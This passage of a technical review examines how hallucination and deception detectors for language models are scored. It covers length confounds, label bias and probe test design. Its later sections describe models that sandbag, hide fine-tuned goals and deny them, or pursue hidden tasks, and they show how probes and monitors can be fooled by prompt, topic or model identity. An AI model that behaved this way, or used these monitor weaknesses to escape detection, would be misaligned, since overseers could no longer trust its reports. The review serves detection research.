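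The way researchers combine cross-validation results can also affect how detectors rank. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and scores each fold with a classifier trained on the others. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors that need only a model's text and token probabilities. Its main tables give the average of the AUROCs from five folds, while its comparisons across models pool the scores from all the folds before computing the AUROC.

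The Long-Text QA data set has only 30 examples, all multi-part questions about regulatory filings. Each fold contains six examples and can supply at most nine pairs, so the fold average uses at most 45 pairs. Pooling allows up to 225 pairs, most of them between examples from different folds. On answers from GPT-5.4, Stacked Hybrid and CoCoA tied for first place with a fold average of 0.725. Stacked Hybrid is a trained classifier, while CoCoA applies a fixed formula to an answer's probability and its similarity to other samples.

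Pooling the folds, which act as strata, could easily break this tie. Stacked Hybrid's scores come from five separately trained classifiers whose scales may differ. Because the failure rate is similar in each fold, such differences would tend to lower its pooled AUROC. CoCoA uses the same formula in every fold, so it doesn't have this problem. Pooling could therefore change which detector ranks first even if the answers and scores stay the same, and 30 examples are too few to tell which detector is better. On all seven data sets in the study, the leading method's confidence interval overlaps that of at least one competitor.

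## Tests that hold answer length fixed

Answer length can be a confounder even in a benchmark with a single task and topic. Many detectors' scores depend on it. For example, a language model's probability for an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below 1, so a longer answer nearly always has a lower probability. A detector that treats low probability as a warning sign will therefore tend to flag long answers.

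Whether a detector's reliance on answer length is a fault depends on why long answers are labeled as failures. Long answers may really be wrong more often, but automatic labeling may also wrongly mark them as failures more often, which raises the score of a detector that makes the same mistakes. Published benchmarks contain both effects. Biased labels need to be improved, but if long answers really are wrong more often, it may make sense to compare answers of similar length or to make no correction.

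### Labels that penalize long answers

Many benchmarks label an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Recall divides the length of that series by the length of the reference, precision divides it by the length of the answer, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" has an F1 score of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 score is 2/7, or about 0.29. A benchmark with an F1 threshold of 0.3 would label this correct answer a hallucination.

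Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what labelling mistakes do to an AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. In a pair with one answer of each label, both labels are right with probability ab. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and then the benchmark rewards the wrong order. Otherwise the two answers are both correct or both incorrect. If the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, the order of such a pair is a coin toss, and the terms combine to

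measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The factor a + b − 1 is the same for every detector. If a and b are both 0.9, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would appear to have 0.74 and 0.66, which are too low but in the right order.

The formula no longer holds if the mistakes depend on something that also affects the score. If the labelling procedure tends to pass wrong answers that the detector rates as likely to be right, and to fail right answers that it rates as likely to be wrong, the measured AUROC is too high, and the error differs between detectors. In the extreme case of a procedure that fails exactly the answers longer than 20 words, a word counter would have an AUROC of 1, whatever the answers said. The proof gives only the direction of the error, so its size has to be measured by experiment.

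Santilli and colleagues therefore tested eight uncertainty methods with seven kinds of label, on four sets of questions and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They told the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. The labels included several overlap measures and the verdicts of a larger language model acting as a judge. These are some of the rank correlations that Santilli and colleagues report, with each method's score read as confidence:

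| Method | With answer length | With ROUGE-L labels (F1, threshold 0.3) | With the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Probability of the whole answer | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity (averaged over tokens) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on the judge's labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

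The probability of the whole answer looks like one of the best methods under ROUGE-L and one of the weakest under the judge. Perplexity averages the same token probabilities, and its correlation changes sign. The two probes differ only in their training labels, yet the one trained on ROUGE-L labels appears to have learned mostly length. The AUROCs show the same pattern. Counting tokens or characters did about as well as the actual detectors under most overlap labels, but came last under the judge.

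The judge's labels also agree with human labels more closely than the ROUGE-L labels in the table do. Four people checked 450 answers from one of the models. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 to 0.85 between the judge and each person, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 between any two people. Kappa between the ROUGE-L labels and the human labels was about 0.2, and rose to between 0.71 and 0.75 when ROUGE-L used recall alone, which ignores the length of the answer. A judge can still share other biases with a detector, and Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model for both.

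### Established detectors under a judge's labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for six established detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives AUROCs for four of the detectors, averaged over three sets of questions. Eigenscore measures how widely the model's internal representations of several sampled answers spread out, and eRank estimates how many dimensions such representations occupy.

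| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

On Llama's answers, eRank drops from first to last among these four. Semantic entropy holds up best and ranks first on both models when the judge supplies the labels.

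The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, comes from perplexity on one set of Mistral's answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The researchers divide the drop by the lower figure; dividing by the original gives 31%. Neither percentage means much, because a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Measured from that baseline, perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent skill. This was also the largest drop in 36 cases, and in several of the others the AUROC rose.

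Length is a plausible cause of much of the drop. Eigenscore and eRank correlate with answer length at 0.76 to 0.89 on the two models, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the ROUGE-L threshold, whether right or wrong. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which adds no information, an AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Showing the models five examples of the expected answer format reduced the discrepancy between ROUGE-L and the judge for most detectors. With these examples, eRank averaged 0.707 on Llama under ROUGE-L and 0.678 under the judge.

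Length was still useful with better labels. With the five examples and the judge's labels, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral. The best established detectors scored 0.784 (perplexity) and 0.732 (semantic entropy). The standard deviation of the lengths reached 0.751 on Llama but only 0.610 on Mistral. This standard deviation reflects more than wordiness, since a model that keeps changing its answer also tends to produce answers of different lengths.

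This seems to contradict Santilli and colleagues, who found that answer length ranked last when a judge graded the answers. The instructions given to the models may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues always asked for one complete sentence, and length had no correlation with the judge's verdicts, so almost all of length's apparent ability to detect errors came from the labels. Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, and the wrong ones tended to be longer, so length's apparent ability came partly from the labels and partly from a real correlation with errors.

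### Comparing answers within length bands

Human annotators labeled RAGTruth, the collection of document-based answers from the previous section, so word overlap can't be the problem, but length still matters a great deal. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers into five equal groups by length. For Llama-2 13B, 27% of the shortest answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than that of any of the 46 uncertainty estimators they tested on that model's answers.

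A rise of this size could occur even if sentences in long answers were no more likely to contain errors than those in short ones. An answer counts as a failure if annotators marked even one unsupported passage, so each additional sentence is another chance to fail. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers would fail. Differences between RAGTruth's three tasks probably contribute too.

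Within the five length groups, the token count had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. Answers in the same group have similar lengths by design, so length can hardly separate them, and narrower groups would bring the AUROC even closer to 0.5. The low AUROC therefore confirms that the grouping worked, but it doesn't show whether length is a misleading or a useful signal.

Two of the other detectors use the probability of the whole answer and a check on whether likely alternative words would change the meaning of a claim. Both had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in every length group on Mistral 7B's answers, but were near or below chance within groups on both Llama models. A score based on the model's attention weights ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on Llama-2 13B and did better on longer answers. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that pooled results can hide effects of length, but that length doesn't explain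 the performance of every detector.

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, built test data in which faithful and unfaithful answers were matched by word count. They studied systems that retrieve passages and then answer from them. In each unfaithful answer, a model had made a small unsupported change, such as a different name or date. Across eight combinations of model and question set, a classifier given only the length scored between 0.500 and 0.530, while perplexity scored between 0.81 and 0.91. A combination of perplexity, two other probability measures and the answer's distance from the retrieved text scored between 0.82 and 0.91.

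Length therefore can't explain these results, but the way the researchers made the errors might. A model may assign low probability to an altered date because someone asked for the alteration, yet assign high probability to its own spontaneous mistakes. On 875 human-labelled answers to RAGTruth questions, perplexity averaged only 0.584 and the combined score 0.643.

Perplexity did worse than chance in some tests with unedited answers. When the system retrieved only one passage, perplexity's AUROC was 0.285 for one combination of model and questions and 0.200 for another, so unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones. Ansari and Agrahari suggest that the models filled the gaps from memory, which produces fluent text that the passage doesn't support. The 0.200 figure is very uncertain because only seven of the 100 answers were supported (95% confidence interval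 0.069 to 0.398). With two passages, perplexity scored about 0.75 for both combinations.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) reports a check showing that a detector can pass a test that scores answers in separate length bands. The detector, called the Latent Critic, looks for invented details in an agent's commands to other software. If a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date and the agent books one for March 26, the date is a hallucination, even if it is plausible. The Critic is a small add-on to the agent's own model that processes the command as the agent writes it and then names the invented detail. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh mainly compare it with a separate language model of similar size, trained on the same examples, that only reads the text.

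| Length of command (characters) | Share of bad commands | Latent Critic | Text-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

The Critic scores higher than the judge in every band, though in the third band the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Among the longest tenth of commands, the Critic scored 0.865 and the judge 0.803, but there were only 31 commands in this group.

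The test was also fairly easy, because length predicted failure only weakly. With the failure rates in the table, a detector that used only the length band would have an AUROC of about 0.59. Other shortcuts were available, such as checking whether a value appears anywhere in the conversation, which scored 0.670. The Critic's high scores within bands are good evidence that it detects more than length on this data, but they do not show that it works equally well elsewhere. With a different agent model and unfamiliar tools, its overall AUROC was 0.649, barely above the judge's 0.630.

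### Length as a warning sign in chest X-ray reports

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) takes the opposite view, that length is a useful alarm for hallucinations in models that interpret chest X-rays. Six models answered three kinds of question about each of 856 images, which produced 15,408 answers. Answers with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters and clean ones 402. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.782 over all answers and up to 0.908 for a single model. An alarm set at 745 characters would catch 68.7% of the answers with hallucinations and flag 10.7% of the clean ones. It needs no access to the model's internals and almost no computation.

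The three kinds of question complicate this. One asks whether a particular finding is present, and the model must begin with yes or no. The others ask for a description of all findings or for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the image. The yes-or-no questions get much shorter answers and far fewer hallucinations. The published rates are enough to calculate how well the type of question would predict failure by itself, using a score that ranks yes-or-no questions lowest and differential diagnosis highest:

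| Model | Yes-or-no | Description | Diagnosis | AUROC of length | AUROC of question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 33.9% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 0.908 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.8% | 95.7% | 97.2% | 0.898 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20.9% | 81.7% | 98.8% | 0.881 | 0.89 |

These are the three models on which length worked best, and on all three the type of question works about as well. A hospital knows the type of question before the model answers, so it could get nearly the same ranking without measuring answer length.

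Wang and Li also tested length within each question type and found an AUROC of 0.789 for differential diagnosis, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. They conclude that length is useful for the first two. But these figures still pool the six models. One of them, BiomedCLIP, matches images to a fixed list of findings instead of writing prose, and its answers average 128 characters. It supplies about two-thirds of the clean answers to the diagnosis question. A rule that flags every answer except BiomedCLIP's would have an AUROC of 0.77 on that question, close to the 0.789 for length. To find out whether length helps in judging a particular answer, researchers would have to hold both the question type and the model fixed.

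Wang and Li also argue that length captures most of the predictable risk. A statistical model using length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding question type, case complexity and the answering model's stated confidence raised it only to 0.858. (Fitting a model to a single input doesn't normally change the ranking of answers, so the 0.843 presumably comes from a different subset of answers than the 0.782.) The small gain shows that the predictors overlap, but not that length is the important one, since adding length to question type might produce an equally small gain.

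The alarm still has some value. If an archive contains a mixture of answers and nobody recorded the questions, length would be a sensible way to decide which to review first. It would help a radiologist much less if nearly all the differential diagnoses to be reviewed contained an error.

### Confounder or symptom

In the X-ray data, the question affects both the length of the answer and the chance of failure, so length is a proxy for the question. But length can also result from the failure. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh describe runaway generation, in which the agent's model repeats itself without end. The excessive length is then part of the failure, and a monitor should use it. Comparing only answers of similar length would discard that evidence. Long agent runs raise the same problem, since a stuck agent may keep going until it reaches a limit.

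A stratified AUROC can't distinguish the two situations. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 out of 100 questions. It answers 45 of those briefly and five at length. Of the 50 it doesn't know, it answers 45 at length and guesses briefly on five. Length then has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a within-band AUROC of 0.50. The group-only detector in the earlier two-group example had the same figures, but its score gave no information about the individual case, whereas length here gives a lot of information about the individual answer. The difference lies in what caused the length, which the scores and labels don't record.

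Comparing repeated attempts at the same question can help, because if length still predicts failure among them, the difference must have arisen while the model was answering. Shorter answers can also be the ones that fail. On the problems where Bulut's model sometimes skipped the work, the failed solutions were the short ones, and a monitor that flagged only long solutions would have ranked them as safe.

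Another approach is to change the length and see what happens. Janiak and colleagues gave a model the same questions with different instructions about how much to write:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean length, correct answers | Mean length, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 69.7% | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| Regular | 63.4% | 104.2 | 140.7 |
| Long | 60.4% | 196.9 | 197.1 |

The researchers conclude that writing more contributes to hallucination. The loss of nine percentage points supports this, although an instruction to elaborate may change more than the length. The effect is modest, however, given that the correct answers became almost seven times as long. The last two columns suggest that much of the original difference in length was a symptom of hallucination. When the researchers asked for concise answers, the incorrect ones were more than twice as long as the correct ones. They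 suggest that the model may follow such an instruction more reliably when it is confident. When they asked for long answers, the difference in length disappeared, but about 40% of the answers were still wrong.

In a further experiment on the same kind of data, rewriting trivia questions to make them ambiguous lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 56.4% and made both correct and incorrect answers longer. Ambiguity therefore confounds the relationship between length and correctness. In a benchmark that mixed clear and ambiguous questions, length would predict errors partly because it indicates which questions are ambiguous.

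So it makes sense to hold fixed what was set before the model began to answer, including the question, the model and the requested length, and to be more cautious about adjusting for the length of the answer itself. The requested length is easy to overlook. If a developer set a length alarm using concise answers and later asked for long ones, the alarm would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

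## Controlled tests of deception detectors

Researchers can usually find right and wrong answers of similar length, but deception data often lack this kind of overlap. Language models seldom lie unprompted, so researchers have to produce the lies, usually by instructing a model to deceive, giving it a character with a reason to lie, or fine-tuning it to hide something. The honest answers then come from an ordinary prompt or a different model. If every lie comes from one condition and every honest answer from another, the test set is fully confounded, and a detector can get a perfect score by recognizing the condition.

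### How researchers produce the lies

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The test settings included a trading agent that hides its use of insider tips and a model that deliberately does badly on safety evaluations. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Because the chat was unrelated to deception, differences in topic, format and prompt could all have helped the probe separate the two groups. The researchers acknowledge that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception when there is no intent to deceive.

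One of their two training sets consists of instructed pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses this design and explains it in detail. The system prompt, which sets up the model's role before the conversation starts, describes the assistant as honest in one member of each pair and as deceptive in the other. Both then contain the same true fact with its last five words removed, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe receives only the activations at the words of the fact, because the system prompt contains the label, but those activations also depend on the earlier text. The system prompt is the only difference between the two classes, so the pairs can't show whether a probe detects an intention to deceive or just the instruction.

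*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, and the choice of training data for only 2.5%. The paper interprets this to mean that probes learn patterns of intent, which are the same whether the model lies about whales or about historical dates. The result also fits the explanation that probes learn the wording of the instructions, because such probes would also depend heavily on the prompt and very little on the facts.

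Two common test sets differ in whether the prompt changes between honest and deceptive examples. AI Liar has 27 scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive example. Both examples have the same question and answer, and the situation described in the system prompt determines whether the answer is a lie. Roleplaying has 371 scenarios in which the model plays a character with an incentive to lie. Each scenario has one honest and one deceptive answer to the same question under the same prompt. Roleplaying is therefore stratified by design, and the prompt can't predict the label. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who created Roleplaying, trained a probe that scored 0.964 on it.

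The 0.964 is still a pooled AUROC, which compares each of the 371 lies with each of the 371 honest answers. Only 371 of those 137,641 pairs (0.27%) come from the same scenario. Recognizing the scenario can't help the probe here, because every scenario supplies one answer of each kind. If scores are generally higher in some scenarios than in others, pooling should lower the AUROC, so the probe may be somewhat better within scenarios than 0.964 suggests. Counting how often the lie scores higher than the honest answer from its own scenario would be a simple way to check.

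### Two test sets in one figure

Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on instructed pairs with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on AI Liar and Roleplaying. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.722 on the two sets together. On AI Liar alone, four of the five scored above 0.95, and the best reached 0.992. On Roleplaying, none scored above 0.706.

The pooled AUROC is close to the Roleplaying AUROC because Roleplaying is much larger. The pool has 398 lies and 398 honest answers. Of the possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, about 86.9% come entirely from Roleplaying, 12.6% have one answer from each set, and only 0.5% come entirely from AI Liar. The probe that scored 0.722 on the pool scored 0.706 on Roleplaying and was one of the four above 0.95 on AI Liar. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.82 on the mixed pairs. If the probe had ranked every AI Liar pair backwards and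 left the other pairs unchanged, its pooled AUROC would have dropped by less than 0.005.

The two results also mean different things, because a probe that detects only the effect of the system prompt could do very well on AI Liar but not on Roleplaying, where both answers share a prompt. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that this difference explains the gap between the sets. They attribute the gap between their 0.706 and the earlier 0.964 to model size, which is plausible, though they didn't test a larger model.

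### True and false answers under one persona

Von Klinski and colleagues used two versions of their data to test probes with and without the help of the system prompt. The data cover 1,486 yes-or-no questions, three models and 15 characters, such as a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist. In the first version, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, and in the second, both answers follow the character's prompt. As a further control for Llama, the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt.

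The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 characters and identifies each probe by its training data. All but the last are from earlier work.

| Training data of the probe | Llama 3.3 70B, separate prompts | Llama, shared persona | Llama, shared assistant prompt | Gemma 3 27B, separate / shared persona | Gemma 4 31B, separate / shared persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 | 0.840 / 0.823 | 0.625 / 0.626 |
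| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.735 / 0.668 | 0.672 / 0.215 |
| Instructed pairs, "untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.982 / 0.201 | 0.931 / 0.547 |
| Instructed pairs, "dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.915 / 0.607 |
| Role-play with an incentive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.872 / 0.751 | 0.940 / 0.838 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.962 / 0.595 | 1.000 / 0.171 |
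| Honest and dishonest answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.885 / 0.934 | 0.905 / 0.955 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 | 0.178 / 0.116 | 0.632 / 0.916 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 | 0.360 / 0.500 | 0.473 / 0.471 |
| Statements plus answers that defy an instruction (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.945 / 0.900 | 0.964 / 0.988 |

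Most of the earlier probes do well on Llama when the two answers have separate prompts, but several do much worse when the answers share a persona. Prompt recognition can't fully explain these results, because a probe that detected only the prompt would score about 0.5 when both answers had the same one. The "Did you lie?" probe scores 0.328 on Llama and 0.171 on Gemma 4, which means it ranks most of the pairs backwards.

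The likely reason is that giving both answers the same persona prompt reverses other correlations. In the original Llama data, the true answer is the more probable text in 83% of pairs, and it follows the prompt. After the conspiracy theorist's prompt, the true answer about the Moon landing is less probable and breaks character, so a probe that responds to probability or obedience would rank the answers in the wrong order. Under the shared assistant prompt, the true answer is again more probable and follows the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC is 0.991 there, compared with 0.328 under the shared persona prompt.

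To separate these possibilities, the researchers built three further tests in which the truth conflicts with one suspected confounder at a time:

- For probability, a scoring rule and a series of examples reward false answers, so the model comes to expect another one.
- For the character's belief, the prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- For obedience, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 then appears as (13) and a wrong one as [11].

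On Llama, eight of the nine earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39 on the obedience test. An AUROC of 0.03 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but gives higher lie scores to correct answers that break the rule. The first two tests were easier, and several probes passed them.

The new probe's training data include questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, "always answer with No" comes before a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" still counts as the honest answer. On Llama under the shared persona, a probe trained on statements in a chat without these questions scored 0.885, while a version trained on the same topics with them scored 0.975. The new probe is also nearly perfect on the three extra tests, but this is weaker evidence than the persona result because its designers chose the training data to counter those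 confounders.

Among the earlier probes, only the one trained on honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt stays above 0.88 in every column of the table, which suggests that matched training data help. The "Did you lie?" probe passed all three extra tests on Gemma 4, scoring 0.990 or above, but had its worst persona result on that model, so it must respond to some other confounder that the researchers haven't identified.

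### Recognizing which model wrote the answer

A detector can also separate lies from honest answers by recognizing which model wrote them. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested detectors of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The detectors had no access to the model's activations and used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. They caught 89% of the deceptive answers (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the lies and honest answers came from a mixture of models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when both came from the same model.

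A detector that catches a smaller share of lies may still rank lies above honest answers, because the lies' scores can all fall below the threshold while staying higher than those of the honest answers. An honest-against-honest check gives more direct evidence. In this check, the detectors scored honest answers from two different models and told the two groups apart with high accuracy. A deception detector should be near chance on this test, so a high score shows how much model identity alone could contribute to its measured performance.

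Lin and colleagues found a related problem when a second language model rated how suspicious each answer was. The ratings largely tracked whether the answer was wrong (absolute correlation 0.66). Sandbagging is expected to produce wrong answers, so a rater shouldn't ignore them, but a model that doesn't know the answer produces them too. Lin and colleagues recommend testing with pairs from the same model, controlling for correctness, and including honest-against-honest comparisons.

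Cross-context consistency, described in *Same Question, Different Lies*, did better under these conditions. It compares a model's answers to several paraphrases of one question. A model that lacks the ability should fail in much the same way each time, while one that is pretending has to choose how to fail and may choose differently. Lin and colleagues report that the method caught 67% of sandbagging answers at a false positive rate of 5%. Each comparison involves only one model and one question, so the method cannot detect sandbagging merely by recognizing either one.

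### Lies and honest denials from one model

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such shortcuts from the training data. Their collection, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts. In most of them, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends on whether the final yes or no is true. Both honest and deceptive answers are followed by "yes" in some transcripts and "no" in others, so neither the earlier lie nor the word "yes" alone reveals the label. The researchers also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages.

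When scoring a transcript, they often append a question of this kind, run the probe once with "Yes." as the reply and once with "No.", and take the difference between the two scores. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as the conversation's topic or length, cancels out.

The paper's main result is an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best text-only monitor. SHADE-Arena gives an agent an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, a hidden second task in the system prompt. The positives are the first step that serves the hidden task and every later step in that run. The negatives are the earlier steps of those runs and every step of the honest runs. The AUROC pools 14 scenarios and two kinds of prompt, so the objection to the persona data might seem to apply here too.

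For the three largest agents, the earlier steps of the hidden-task runs make up 29% to 38% of the negatives and have the same system prompt as the positives. An overall AUROC of 0.987 requires an AUROC of at least 0.95 against these earlier steps, even if the probe separates the positives from the honest runs perfectly. A hidden task in the prompt therefore can't explain the result. Timing might explain some of it, because the positive steps always come later in their runs.

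For a test without an instruction to lie, the researchers used eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6 27B that each pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked. The lies are a model's denials of its own goal, and the honest answers are the same model's denials of goals it doesn't have. For the baseline in the second column, the researchers ask the model whether it responded truthfully and compare the probabilities of the two replies, without using a probe. In the last column, the conversation includes an earlier task and the model's answer to it, which shows the hidden behavior when a lie follows.

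| Hidden behavior | Model's own reply | Probe | Probe, after an earlier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Flatters certain researchers | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Does badly at mathematics in English | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
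| Recommends a fictional cloud company | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each row holds the model fixed, but the topic of the question still predicts the label, because every lie answers a question about the model's own goal and every honest denial answers a question about some other goal. The last column has the same problem because the earlier tasks also differ in subject, which could explain part of the improvement.

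The cloud-company model can be used to check this. It has its hidden goal only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. For free users, it behaves like the original model, so its denial of the goal is true. For enterprise users, the probe separated false denials of the goal from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, the AUROC was 0.745, even though both groups of answers were honest.

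This second figure in effect compares honest answers with other honest answers, and it is well above 0.5, so either the topic affects the scores or fine-tuning left some trace of the goal in the free setting. But at a strict threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise users, about 2% of the other denials to enterprise users, and 2% of the true denials of the same goal to free users. If the topic alone triggered the probe, it would have flagged the denials to free users too, and if the enterprise line alone triggered it, it would have flagged the answers to every question. Only the combination triggered it, which is good evidence that the probe detects something closely tied to the false denial. However, only one of the eight models had this test, and its goal was unusually clean.

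### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four language models wrote, divided into seven data sets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the hardest set, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has been shown to know it. On this set, the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12. A probe trained the same way but on the model's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.936.

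The higher figure is weaker evidence of lie detection than it appears, because on Llama 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations. One detector in the study behaved almost exactly like this rule. It flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.91.

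To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues took only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these are lies and 112 are honest. They tested several detectors:

- A persona direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones.
- A knowledge direction is the difference between its activations after questions it can answer and after questions nobody can answer. The same scripted denial follows every question.
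- The sum of the two scores serves as a third detector.
- The supervised probe is the middle-layer probe described above, trained on instructed pairs.

The table also shows each detector's average AUROC over five Liars' Bench data sets and the average share of lies it caught when the researchers set a separate threshold for each data set to flag 1% of that set's honest answers. Setting separate thresholds is the same idea as the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, with the data set as the covariate.

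| Detector (Llama 3.3 70B) | Average AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false positives | AUROC on identical denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona direction | 0.899 | 47% | 0.721 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 21% | 0.793 |
| Sum of the two | 0.906 | 38% | 0.787 |
| Supervised probe | 0.778 | 32% | 0.779 |

A detector with an average AUROC of 0.90 can still miss more than half of the lies at this strict threshold. AUROC is also a poor guide to which detector catches the most lies there, since the knowledge direction has a higher average AUROC than the supervised probe but catches fewer. Across all four models, none of the six detectors tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' figure of 95% to 99% came from a test that used different lies as well as different honest text (unrelated chat), so the choice of honest text can't account for the whole gap.

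The AUROCs in the last column should be compared with 0.733, not 0.5. Al Zami and colleagues also scored the identical denials with 1,000 random directions in the model's activation space, and 2.5% of these had an AUROC above 0.733. The lies and the honest denials follow different questions, and a random direction can presumably pick up some of that difference. By this standard, the persona direction shows no skill beyond picking up differences in wording, while the knowledge direction shows a little. On the full set, where the wording also differs, 2.5% of random directions had an AUROC above 0.926.

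The results on other models are mixed. The knowledge direction was clearly above the random range on Mistral (0.840 against an upper limit of 0.755), barely above it on Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), and inside it on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. Matching the wording of the replies does not control for differences in the questions. A stronger design would compare a lie and an honest denial in reply to the same question, which requires two versions of a model with different knowledge.

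The researchers came close to this with a model fine-tuned to hold information about the user's gender but deny having it. They fed the same transcripts to the original model and compared the two sets of activations. A detector that relied only on the text should do about equally well on both. On Llama, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.861 with the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.629 with the original's. But the limit for random directions was 0.824, only slightly below 0.861. The same test failed on Mistral, where the AUROC was 0.440.

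### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar lies

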